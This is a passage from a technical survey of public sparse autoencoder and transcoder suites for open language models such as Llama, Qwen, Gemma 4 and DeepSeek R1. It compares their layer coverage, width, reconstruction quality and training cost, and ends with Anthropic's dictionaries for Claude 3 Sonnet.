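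Inserting the 128k SAE at layer 15 raises the model's prediction loss by 0.162. The plots show increases of roughly 0.1 at layer 7 and 0.3 at layer 23, so reconstruction errors raise loss more in later layers. The paper's plots also show loss rising by about 0.01 at most for attention-output SAEs, and by 1 or more at the worst residual-stream layers. This contradicts the paper's claim that residual-stream SAEs generally do better than the others on loss as well as on sparsity and explained variance. Lieberum and colleagues also found larger loss increases for residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 2.

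To check whether the latents are interpretable, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 texts that most strongly activated each of 768 latents and had it score how clear the pattern was. About half of these latents came from ordinary ReLU SAEs trained for comparison, and they scored about the same as the rest. The researchers then checked a subset by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable. Both checks used only the strongest activations, which tend to be the easiest to interpret. A latent that activates most strongly on texts about wars may also activate weakly on many other things.

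In a case study in the Llama Scope paper, the 128k SAE at layer 15 has a latent that activates only on Brexit, while the closest match in the 32k SAE is a general latent for historical movements. The paper presents this as evidence that wider SAEs learn new features as well as frequent combinations of old ones. The case study covers a single cluster of latents about wars, pandemics and other disasters, so it doesn't show how often wider SAEs learn new features.

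The same group also made Llama Scope R1, which Neuronpedia lists as SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama 3.1 8B on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model. Comparing the two suites may help researchers study what reasoning training changes, but not the effects of model size, because both models have eight billion parameters. Neuronpedia's list doesn't give the layers or widths of Llama Scope R1, so it may not have a counterpart for each of the 256 original dictionaries.

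Other dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B also add coverage at the same model size. Neuronpedia lists an SAE from the research group EleutherAI, trained with "multi TopK", where the loss also includes the reconstruction error with more latents active. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has one at layer 19. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced Andy Arditi's SAEs for the instruction-tuned version, which come from work with Chen that reproduced earlier findings on "misaligned persona" features.

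### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team released its suite on 30 April 2026 and published a paper, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in May. The suite covers the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 generations. Both include mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. "A3B" in a model's name means that about three billion parameters are active on each token.

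| Model | Type | Version | Layers covered | Length of activation vector | Width and TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | dense | base | all 28 | 2,048 | 32k at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | dense | base | all 36 | 4,096 | 64k at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | base | all 48 | 2,048 | 32k at 50, 128k at 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | dense | base | all 24 | 2,048 | 32k at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | dense | base | all 32 | 4,096 | 64k at 50 and 100 |
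| Qwen3.5-27B | dense | instruction-tuned | all 64 | 5,120 | 80k at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | base | all 40 | 2,048 | 32k at 50, 128k at 100 |

Qwen-Scope describes 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models. Each group has one SAE per layer, and the suite has 544 in total. All are trained on the residual stream, so researchers can use them to see what a Qwen model represents at each layer, but not to separate what attention added from what the MLP added. The suite has no transcoders.

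Layers are numbered from 1 in the paper but from 0 in the files, so layer 32 in the paper is layer 31 in the software library SAELens. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, a list of the dictionaries that SAELens can load, starts at "layer0" and gives the exact width of the 27B model's SAEs as 81,920 latents.

The Qwen Team trained the SAEs on samples of its own pretraining data, which outsiders can't inspect. It added a loss term to revive inactive latents, and reports that almost all the SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead ones. It also left out extremely large activations, which appear most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B at the first token of a text. These SAEs may therefore reconstruct a first token badly, so skipping that position is safer.

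The paper gives no reconstruction errors or delta losses in its account of training, and its evidence of quality comes mainly from applications. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they activated on the bad response, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it while the model generated its answer. The Chinese disappeared and the answer stayed on topic. In another example, strengthening a latent for classical Chinese moved a modern story into a classical style. These selected cases show that some latents affect the output as expected, but not what share of a dictionary's latents would do so or how much of an activation the dictionary misses.

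The team also used the SAEs to train models. During fine-tuning, it penalised latents tied to particular languages to reduce unwanted language switching. During reinforcement learning, it strengthened latents for repetition to generate bad examples for the model to learn from. Other uses include a classifier for toxic text. These uses need SAEs only for the model being trained, which may be why the suite is better for work on one model than for comparing models.

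### Why the Qwen models make an awkward size series

Qwen3.5 has four models from 2B to 35B with an SAE at every layer. This coverage makes it look like the best family outside Gemma for studying the effect of size, but each of the two larger models also differs from the smaller ones in something besides size.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether larger models have more latents for declining harmful requests, and finds few in the 2B and 9B models but many in the 27B. The 27B is also the only one of the three whose SAEs come from an instruction-tuned model, and models usually learn to decline during instruction tuning, so the researcher can't determine from the count alone whether size or instruction tuning explains the difference.

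The 35B avoids this problem because its SAEs are for the base model, but its size is ambiguous because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It is the largest model in the suite by total parameters (35 billion), but close to the smallest by parameters used per token (about three billion) or by the length of its activation vectors (the same as the 2B's).

For the dense models, the Qwen Team set the dictionary width at 16 times the length of the activation vector, so the 27B has 13.5 times as many parameters as the 2B but only 2.5 times as many latents in each dictionary. For the MoE models, the wider SAEs also have twice as many active latents, so a difference between the 32k and 128k versions could come from either the width or the number of active latents.

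Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B are well matched for comparing sizes, as are Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. All four are dense base models, and the larger model in each pair has about four and a half times as many parameters. A result that appears in both pairs would be reasonable evidence of an effect of size, though only below 10B parameters. The SAEs for the 2B and 35B models of Qwen3.5 have the same width, TopK (50) and input length, so this pair is useful for comparing dense and MoE models.

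Applying the 9B's base SAEs to the tuned 9B would allow a comparison with the 27B in which both models are tuned. Lieberum and colleagues found that this kind of transfer worked well in Gemma 2 9B, and *Llama Scope* reports similar results for most layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A newer test gave much worse results. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, Andrew Tawfeek (2026) ran SAEs for the base version of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on the tuned version. Variance explained (one minus FVU) was about −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35.

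An error a thousand times the variance probably means that tuning changed the scale or average position of the activations. A dictionary that merely lacked some chat concepts would have a much smaller error. The repair also took little training, which fits this explanation. Tawfeek trained the same SAEs further on about 25 million tokens of the tuned model's activations, and variance explained rose to between 0.81 and 0.87. This is one person's work on three layers, and he has not yet measured the effect on the model's predictions. It is still enough reason to test a base SAE, including one for Qwen, on a tuned model before relying on it there.

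### Smaller releases up to about 35 billion parameters

Most of the remaining SAEs come from a few people. David Chanin made the base SAEs that Tawfeek adapted. He publishes partly through Decode Research, the group that supports Neuronpedia. His *Gemma 4 SAEs* also covers the smaller E2B and the much larger 31B, and his SAEs appear in Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-4B*. Andy Arditi made SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* shows the layer 11 SAE, and separate pages such as *gpt-oss-20b · 7-resid-post-aa* show the others. Bartosz Cywinski made an SAE for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 32B, and it appears in Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1125-32B*.

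Three other releases cover every layer of a model. *gemma-loupe* covers Gemma 4 E2B, Adam Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers Gemma 4 31B, and *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers a newer Qwen model, using only text about programming. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski have also released transcoders for Circuit Tracer, an open-source tool that draws attribution graphs.

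The table counts layers from zero and gives those that appear on Neuronpedia or in a release's own description. Some repositories may contain more.

| Model | Made by | Kind | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Chanin | Matryoshka SAE | 17 | 65k |
| Gemma 4 E2B | *gemma-loupe* | TopK SAE | all 35 | 49k |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Chanin | Matryoshka SAE | 7, 21, 35 | 65k |
| Gemma 4 31B | Chanin | Matryoshka SAE | 30 | 131k |
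| Gemma 4 31B | Kruger | TopK SAE | all 60 | 43k |
| Qwen3-4B | Hanna and Piotrowski | transcoder | 19 and others | 164k |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Chanin | Matryoshka SAE | 15 | 65k |
| Qwen3.8-27B | code-domain suite | TopK SAE | all 64 | 41k |
| gpt-oss-20b | Arditi | BatchTopK SAE | 3, 7, 11, 15, 23 | 131k |
| Olmo 3 32B | Cywinski | BatchTopK SAE | 32 | 131k |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, so a complicated token can activate more latents than a simple one.

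A model name without a suffix means a base model from Google but a tuned model from Qwen, because Google adds "-it" to the names of tuned models and Qwen adds "-Base" to the names of base models. By these conventions, Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs are for base models and his Qwen3.5-4B SAE is for a tuned one. The size in a name may also differ from the full parameter count. The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", and *gemma-loupe* gives that model's full count as 5.1 billion parameters.

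When a release covers only one layer, that layer tends to be near the middle of the model. This makes Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs useful for comparing base models of different sizes, despite their thin coverage. They cover layer 17 of 35 in the E2B, layer 21 of 42 in the E4B and layer 30 of 60 in the 31B, all about halfway through. One person made all three sets, and they form a more consistent series at that depth than Qwen-Scope does, though the 31B's dictionary is twice as wide as the other two. Olmo 3 has a similar but less closely matched pair. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* includes layer 16 of the 32-layer 7B model, and Cywinski's SAE covers layer 32 of the 64-layer 32B model. Both layers are halfway through, but the 7B has Matryoshka SAEs and the 32B has an ordinary BatchTopK one.

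Published quality results for these sets are scarce, and Tawfeek's checks show that short tests are not enough. Earlier measurements of variance explained for Chanin's E4B SAEs on the base model, using seven short texts of about 50 tokens, ranged from 0.87 to 0.89. On longer passages of ordinary text, Tawfeek got 0.19 at layer 7, 0.75 at layer 21 and 0.79 at layer 35. A tiny share of tokens caused most of the drop. At layer 7, the worst 0.1% of tokens accounted for 88% of the total squared error, and excluding them raised the score to 0.90. A test on short, clean sentences could easily miss such rare failures.

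Coverage of every layer is also less useful if few of the latents are labeled. Kruger's SAEs cover every layer of a 31B model, which is rare for one person's work, and have about 2.6 million latents in all. Labels exist for only 50 latents per layer, or 3,000 in total, which is about one in 860. Kruger had Claude and GPT-4o label each of these independently, which is a sensible check, but users have to interpret the rest themselves.

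The Qwen3.8-27B suite was trained only on code, because its makers wanted to select latents to help train a smaller "draft" model, which proposes tokens for the large model to accept or reject. Each SAE saw 110 million tokens, compared with 4 billion for even the narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope. The makers also kept checkpoints from after the first 50 million tokens, because these handle the model's reasoning text better. By their measure, the reconstruction penalty on that text is 8.5% with the early checkpoints and 16% with the final ones, apparently because of the extra training on code. If these SAEs show no latent for some legal or medical concept, that is very weak evidence that Qwen3.8-27B doesn't represent it.

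The models available for circuit analysis are still mostly small. Neuronpedia's entry for Qwen3-4B shows a Circuit Tracer transcoder with 163,840 latents at layer 19, ten times the width of the original Gemma Scope transcoders but narrower than the widest in Gemma Scope 2. Neuronpedia's example attribution graph uses Gemma 2 2B. Qwen-Scope has no SAEs for Qwen3-4B, so a researcher who finds a circuit in that model can't look up the same latents in that larger suite. Jakob Hansen points to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Qwen3 models from the company BluelightAI, which also work with Circuit Tracer.

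These small releases seem to depend heavily on what compute and interest are available. For example, *a bunch of matryoshka saes* covers every residual-stream layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B, using compute left over at the end of a research programme. Relying on leftover compute favours small models, because it can be enough to cover all their layers.

### What a listing on Neuronpedia means

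Neuronpedia is the easiest place to look for dictionaries, but some of the models it lists have no SAE. The site also hosts other tools, such as a viewer for attention heads. One of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into text and has no dictionary of latents, so a tool with "autoencoder" in its name may not be an SAE.

Neuronpedia has an SAE for Gemma 4 31B, Chanin's at layer 30. However, in the *Gemma 4 SAEs* release, visitors can't run their own text through the 31B model, and the same is true of Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3.5-4B. They can only see examples Neuronpedia has already collected. For Gemma 4 31B, these come from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. A latent that activates once in a million tokens would have about two examples, too few to tell what it responds to. Passages this short also can't show a latent that responds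 to something built up over several pages.

Neuronpedia's list of models includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash in October 2026, but the site lists no SAE for it. The model is most likely listed because of the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that uses a model's gradients to estimate how activations at one layer affect a later one. *Jacobian Lens* is a collection of ready-made lenses for models on the site.

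The lens takes far fewer resources to make than an SAE suite. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes a separate developer's lenses for this model, which used just 25 short passages of text although the model has about 280 billion parameters. A model can therefore have a lens long before anyone trains an SAE on it.

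## Dictionaries for models of 70 billion parameters and more, and why there are so few

Released suites that cover every layer stop at 35 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in *Qwen-Scope*. Above that, public SAEs seem to exist for only three language models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason, and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. There are four of these SAEs, all from early 2025, and each covers a single layer.

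### Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B

In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduced two SAEs for instruction-tuned models. The SAE for Llama 3.3 70B reads the residual stream at layer 50 of the model's 80 layers and has an L0 of 121. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reads layer 19 of 32 and has an L0 of 91. Counting from zero, both layers are a little over 60% of the way through their models. Goodfire trained both SAEs on their models' activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the chat collections used for Gemma Scope 2.

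The width of the 70B SAE follows from the size of its file. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* lists a 4.3 GB file of 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each. Activation vectors in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 numbers, and the encoder and decoder each need one weight for every combination of a latent and one of those numbers. For a width of $M$, the file size is therefore

$$2 \times 8{,}192 \times M \times 4 \text{ bytes}.$$

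With $M$ = 65,536 this comes to 4.29 GB, and the biases add less than a megabyte. A 32k dictionary would take 2.1 GB and a 128k one 8.6 GB, so the width must be 64k, which is eight times the length of the activation vector.

Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents from the 70B SAE and 30% from the 8B one before release, according to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. That is about 2,300 latents for the 70B SAE, and the removals complicate any count of latents across the two models. Some of the removed latents were dead and others were harmful, and most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of crimes in the chat data. The 70B file is larger than the 4.1 GB it would be without the removed latents, so Goodfire probably blanked their weights and left the entries in place. If so, a couple of thousand latents in the file will never activate. Safety researchers can ask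 Goodfire for the removed latents.

Goodfire was surprised by the range of concepts in a dictionary trained only on chats. Goodfire found clusters of latents for biomedicine, physics, programming, cognitive biases, and the sounds and letters of words. Latents for chat formatting and for the knowledge cutoff date that appears in every conversation tended to be far from the other latents.

Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a latent for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4 the answer included a few pirate phrases, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong and distances were in nautical units, and at 1.4 all the facts were wrong. Claude, which scored the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave the answer at 1.4 a high score. The latent clearly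 controls style, but anyone who measures steering with an automatic score like this one could miss the factual errors it introduces.

There is less published evidence of how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Goodfire reports that it checked the usual measures of sparsity and fidelity, but the announcement gives only the L0 values. A user who needs the delta loss or FVU has to run the 70B model to measure it.

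For about a year, many users could avoid running the model and the SAE themselves by using Ember, a hosted service that Goodfire launched in December 2024. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated Ember's API and its interface for the SAE. The weights were still on Hugging Face in September 2026. The latents also have pages on Neuronpedia, where *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf* was still online in July 2026. According to an earlier Neuronpedia page, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*, visitors couldn't run their own text through the model. The July page has a search box for this, so that may have changed.

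### Two SAEs for DeepSeek R1

The largest model with a public SAE is DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for it, one trained on general reasoning problems and one on OpenR1-Math, a large mathematics dataset. Both take activations from layer 37 of R1's 61 layers, about the same relative depth as in the two Llama models. According to its configuration in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics SAE has a TopK of 128 and 28,672 latents, four times the 7,168 numbers in the activation vector. That is less than half the width of the Llama 70B SAE, although R1 has almost ten times as many parameters.

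R1 needs about 671 GB of memory at one byte per parameter, which exceeds the 640 GB available on eight 80 GB GPUs. Goodfire therefore also published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each latent. Researchers can use these to interpret latents without running R1, but they must run it to see which latents are active on their own prompts. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* notes that one of the two SAEs was wrong until a corrected upload on 17 April, so copies downloaded before then may contain the error.

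Goodfire found two oddities when it steered R1. Strengthening a latent from the first token of the reasoning had no useful effect, and steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning starts with "Okay,", and Goodfire guesses that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. Goodfire also found that steering some latents too strongly brought back R1's original behaviour before the text became incoherent.

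Goodfire had not seen either effect in models without reasoning training, but it had not studied them systematically. R1 is also far larger than the models Goodfire had steered before, so its size could be the cause rather than its reasoning training. Repeating the experiments on the 8B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

### Other work above 35 billion parameters

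The fourth public SAE, in qresearch's *SAEs*, is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its name indicates layer 48, and its date on Hugging Face is late January 2025. Goodfire's SAE for the original model is only two layers later, so researchers could use the two to roughly compare a 70B model before and after reasoning training.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes SAEs trained on all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, but each has only 8,192 latents, the same as the number of dimensions in the activation vector. If the model represents more features than it has dimensions, a dictionary this narrow can't give each feature its own latent. Full layer coverage is therefore possible at 70B, at least with narrow dictionaries.

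Goodfire's later *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters. This SAE is not on Goodfire's September 2026 list of its public models. The newest language-model SAE on that list is from August 2025, for gpt-oss-20b.

As of October 2026, there appear to be no public SAEs from after April 2025 for models above 35 billion parameters, and no public transcoders, crosscoders or CLTs from any date for models that large. Llama 3.3 70B has a natural language autoencoder, but this has no dictionary. Open models have kept growing. In July, Willison (2026) noted the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many as the largest model with a layer-complete suite.

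### What a layer-complete suite would cost

Google's two suites show the scale of the computing and storage involved. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, but they don't report how much computing they used.

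Llama 3.3 70B has $P$ = 70 billion parameters, $L$ = 80 layers and activation vectors of $n$ = 8,192 numbers. Suppose a group trains one SAE per layer on the residual stream, each with $M$ = 131,072 latents (128k) and trained on $D$ = 4 billion tokens, and stores each number in $b$ = 2 bytes.

| Cost | Formula for one layer | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | $D\,n\,b$ | 66 TB | 5.2 PB |
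| SAE weights | $2\,n\,M$ | 2.1 billion | 172 billion |
| Operations to train the SAEs | $6 \cdot 2nM \cdot D$ | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to run the model | $2\,P\,D$ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The last two rows use the common rules of thumb that running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token and training takes about six. Together, the SAEs have about two and a half times as many weights as the model they describe.

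Running the model takes the same amount of compute in both columns because one pass produces the activations for every layer. For a single SAE, this pass takes about ten times as much compute as training the SAE. (An SAE at layer 50 needs only the first 51 layers, which saves about a third.) For SAEs on all 80 layers, training takes about seven times as much compute as running the model. A group that runs a 70B model to train one SAE could therefore train SAEs for a few more layers with little extra compute, provided it can store their activations.

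Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 gives a rough idea of the time involved. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines took about six hours to process 3 billion tokens. The compressed activations for one layer filled about 33 TB. Kimi K2 uses around 32 billion parameters per token, which implies about 110 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU. At that rate, the 70B suite in the table would take about 12,000 GPU hours, or a week on 70 GPUs, which is a lot for a university group but not for an AI company.

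A suite as thorough as Gemma Scope would take much more compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's 128k SAEs on 8 billion tokens and covered three sites at several sparsity levels. Doing the same with five sparsity levels would multiply the training compute in the table by 30, to about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. That is almost 40% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and it excludes the second width.

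Storage needs also grow with model size. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations for Gemma Scope at 4 bytes per number. At that precision, storing activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in every layer of the 70B model would take 21 PB, nearly as much as all the activations stored for Gemma Scope.

A group can avoid storing activations by generating them during training, as He and colleagues did for Llama Scope. To run the model only once, the group would then have to train all 80 SAEs at once. With a standard optimizer, each weight needs about 16 bytes of memory during training. The total for all 80 is 2.7 TB, which would take 35 GPUs with 80 GB each, not counting the memory for the model itself. Training a few SAEs at a time needs less memory but means running the model again for each set. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually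 at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They add that generating activations during training makes more sense when disk space is limited or the settings are known in advance.

Cross-layer transcoders are a different order of expense. With 3,240 decoders for 80 layers, the number of decoder weights is

$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,n\,M = 3{,}240 \times 8{,}192 \times 131{,}072 \approx 3.5 \text{ trillion}.$$

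This is 50 times the size of the model and more than three times the parameter count Google reports for all of Gemma Scope 2. The total depends heavily on the number of latents per layer. Spreading 512k latents over the whole model would give each layer about 6,500 and need 174 billion decoder weights, about as many as the 80 SAEs.

By the same formulas, a larger model needs many more dictionary weights, which is why coverage decreases as models grow. Llama 3.3 70B has about three times as many layers as Gemma 2 2B, and its activation vectors are three and a half times as long. A set of SAEs covering every layer therefore has 11 times as many weights for Llama as for Gemma if the SAE width is fixed. It has 39 times as many if the width grows in proportion to the activation vector, as it does for the dense models in Qwen-Scope. A CLT with a fixed number of latents per layer has 33 times as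 many. Leaving out layers is the simplest way to limit the number of weights.

### Cheaper ways to train

Neighbouring layers often have similar residual streams, so one SAE may work for several of them. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) measured the angle between activations at different layers, grouped the layers with the smallest angles and trained one SAE per group. Each SAE was trained on a billion activations drawn at random from the layers in its group.

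If running the model costs $A$ and training one SAE costs $T$, using $G$ groups instead of $L$ separate SAEs saves a share of

$$1 - \frac{A + G\,T}{A + L\,T}.$$

In the 70B example, $A$ is about 11 times $T$. Grouping the layers in pairs ($G$ = 40) would save 44% of the compute, and grouping them in fours ($G$ = 20) would save 66%. Storage could also fall, because each group needs only one layer's activation per token.

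Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models, the largest with a billion parameters. It cut training compute by up to half, with slightly worse reconstruction than one SAE per layer and similar interpretability scores. They also tried using the same compute to train a smaller SAE for every layer. In the largest model, prediction loss rose by 6.4% with groups chosen by angle, 6.6% with evenly spaced groups, and 8.1% with the smaller SAEs. In the smallest model, evenly spaced groups did better than groups chosen by angle, so how the layers are grouped seems to matter less than whether they share an SAE.

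No one has tested whether this holds at 70B. A model with 80 layers may have more near-duplicate layers to merge than Pythia 1B, which has 16. But a shared SAE is poorly suited to finding which layer in a group a feature first appears in, and that is one of the main reasons to want SAEs for every layer.

Starting from trained single-layer SAEs, as McDougall and colleagues did for their crosscoders and CLTs, also shortens training. But the finished CLT has just as many decoders, so this does little to reduce the 3.5 trillion weights. It also requires SAEs at every layer, which no public release offers for a 70B model at a useful width.

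Adapting an SAE from a closely related model looks more promising. Tawfeek repaired base-model SAEs for the tuned Gemma 4 E4B with about 25 million tokens, less than 1% of the 4 billion tokens used in the example above. Someone could try the same with Goodfire's SAE on other models derived from Llama 3.3 70B, though only at layer 50.

### Users, licences and company priorities

A suite is only useful to people who can run the model. Llama 3.3 70B takes 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least two large GPUs. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 TB. With fewer outside users, there is less reason to pay for a release. Hosting can widen access, as Ember did, but researchers then depend on a company to keep the service running.

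Licences seem to explain little of the shortage. Goodfire's Llama SAEs come under Meta's licences for the models, which add conditions. R1 and its SAEs have the permissive MIT licence, yet R1 has SAEs at only one layer. Kimi K2's licence requires very large commercial users to display the model's name, which doesn't hinder research.

Company priorities probably matter more. Google has no open 70B model for a suite to cover, because its open Gemma models are small and its larger Gemini models are closed. Alibaba has published much larger Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, but Qwen-Scope stops at 35 billion. Goodfire has trained an SAE on a trillion-parameter model but has not listed it for download, and its research posts from mid-2026 are mostly about the geometry of representations. None of these companies has explained its choice, so the motives are a guess.

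Safety could also become a reason not to release SAEs. Goodfire argued in 2024 that releasing SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B did not meaningfully raise risks such as help with biological weapons, because the model itself was not capable enough. That argument gets weaker as open models become more capable. Goodfire said it would develop safety tests as it scaled up.

### Whether SAEs are worth the expense

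Some researchers doubt that SAEs are worth training for models of any size. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not in the training data. Classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than linear probes, which learn a single direction from labelled examples. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

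This result is more awkward for large models because an SAE takes far more resources than a linear probe. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B has about 8,000 weights, while a 128k SAE at the same layer has 2.1 billion.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from tests of Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting steered the models better than any of the tested methods that change their activations. SAEs were also worse at detecting concepts than simple methods such as taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

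Part of the problem may be how people choose latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, selected latents by their effect on the model's output instead of by the texts that activate them, and got results competitive with supervised methods. The choice of dictionary also matters, since Goodfire found that SAEs narrower and sparser than usual were better for steering. It expected wider ones to be better for classification. If so, a general-purpose suite will be worse at each task than SAEs trained for that task.

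A more basic reply, made by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, is that these tests measure the wrong thing. Probes and prompts need someone to name the concept first, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. McDougall and colleagues likewise point to research that used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucination and to identify secret knowledge in a model.

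I find this reply convincing as a defence of SAEs, but it is a stronger argument for a few good dictionaries than for one at every layer. A single SAE in the middle of a 70B model can already reveal unexpected concepts. The reason to cover all 80 layers is circuit analysis, where the evidence is still preliminary even for small models.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its negative results on SAEs. The release is compatible with those results, since the team had said that SAEs would remain one of its tools, and a suite lets others look for uses that the team did not find. Goodfire calls SAEs a central part of today's toolbox but doesn't think they solve interpretability, and it cites early evidence that scale alone won't fix their incomplete reconstructions.

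The negative results come from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether SAEs do better or worse relative to probes at 70B. Researchers could test this at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE, which would take far less compute than training SAEs for the other 79 layers.

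## What Anthropic's dictionaries cover and what was found with them

Public dictionaries are scarce for models above 35 billion parameters, but Anthropic has been training its own on commercial Claude models since 2024. Two findings from these unreleased dictionaries are especially worth testing on open models of different sizes. One is that a larger model shares more of its latents between languages than a smaller one. The other is that Claude can choose a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with it.

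### One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of March 2024. They have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents (1M, 4M and 34M for short) and use ReLU with an L1 penalty. Their activations come from the residual stream halfway through the fine-tuned model that customers were using.

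The team chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. On average, fewer than 300 latents are active on a token, and the reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variance.

The best-known latent, from the 34M SAE, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and weaker ones include other landmarks. Templeton and colleagues also gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this latent had the highest average activation in each. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the team fixed the latent at ten times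 its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Another latent, from the 1M SAE, responds to errors in computer code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Setting the latent to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. When it was set to minus five times the maximum, the model responded to code containing a bug with the output that the corrected code would have produced.

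The researchers picked these latents because they were easy to interpret or interesting, so they don't show what a typical latent is like. A comparison of 100 random latents from the 1M SAE with 100 random neurons is better evidence. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict activations on new text, and the latents were considerably more interpretable on average. Most latents also don't closely match any single neuron, since 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

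An SAE at one layer can also show a partly finished computation. The researchers gave Claude a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two latents that most favoured "sad" over "happy" represented wanting to be alone and sadness. By the middle layer, the model had apparently begun to infer John's mood and still represented what he had said. SAEs at this layer alone can't show which earlier layers made the inference or how later layers used it.

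### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the 34-million-latent SAE. To find out which concepts were missing, they checked 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

For each concept, the researchers ran a short prompt ending with its name and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. The researchers then compared the results with how often the name appears in a sample resembling the SAE's training data.

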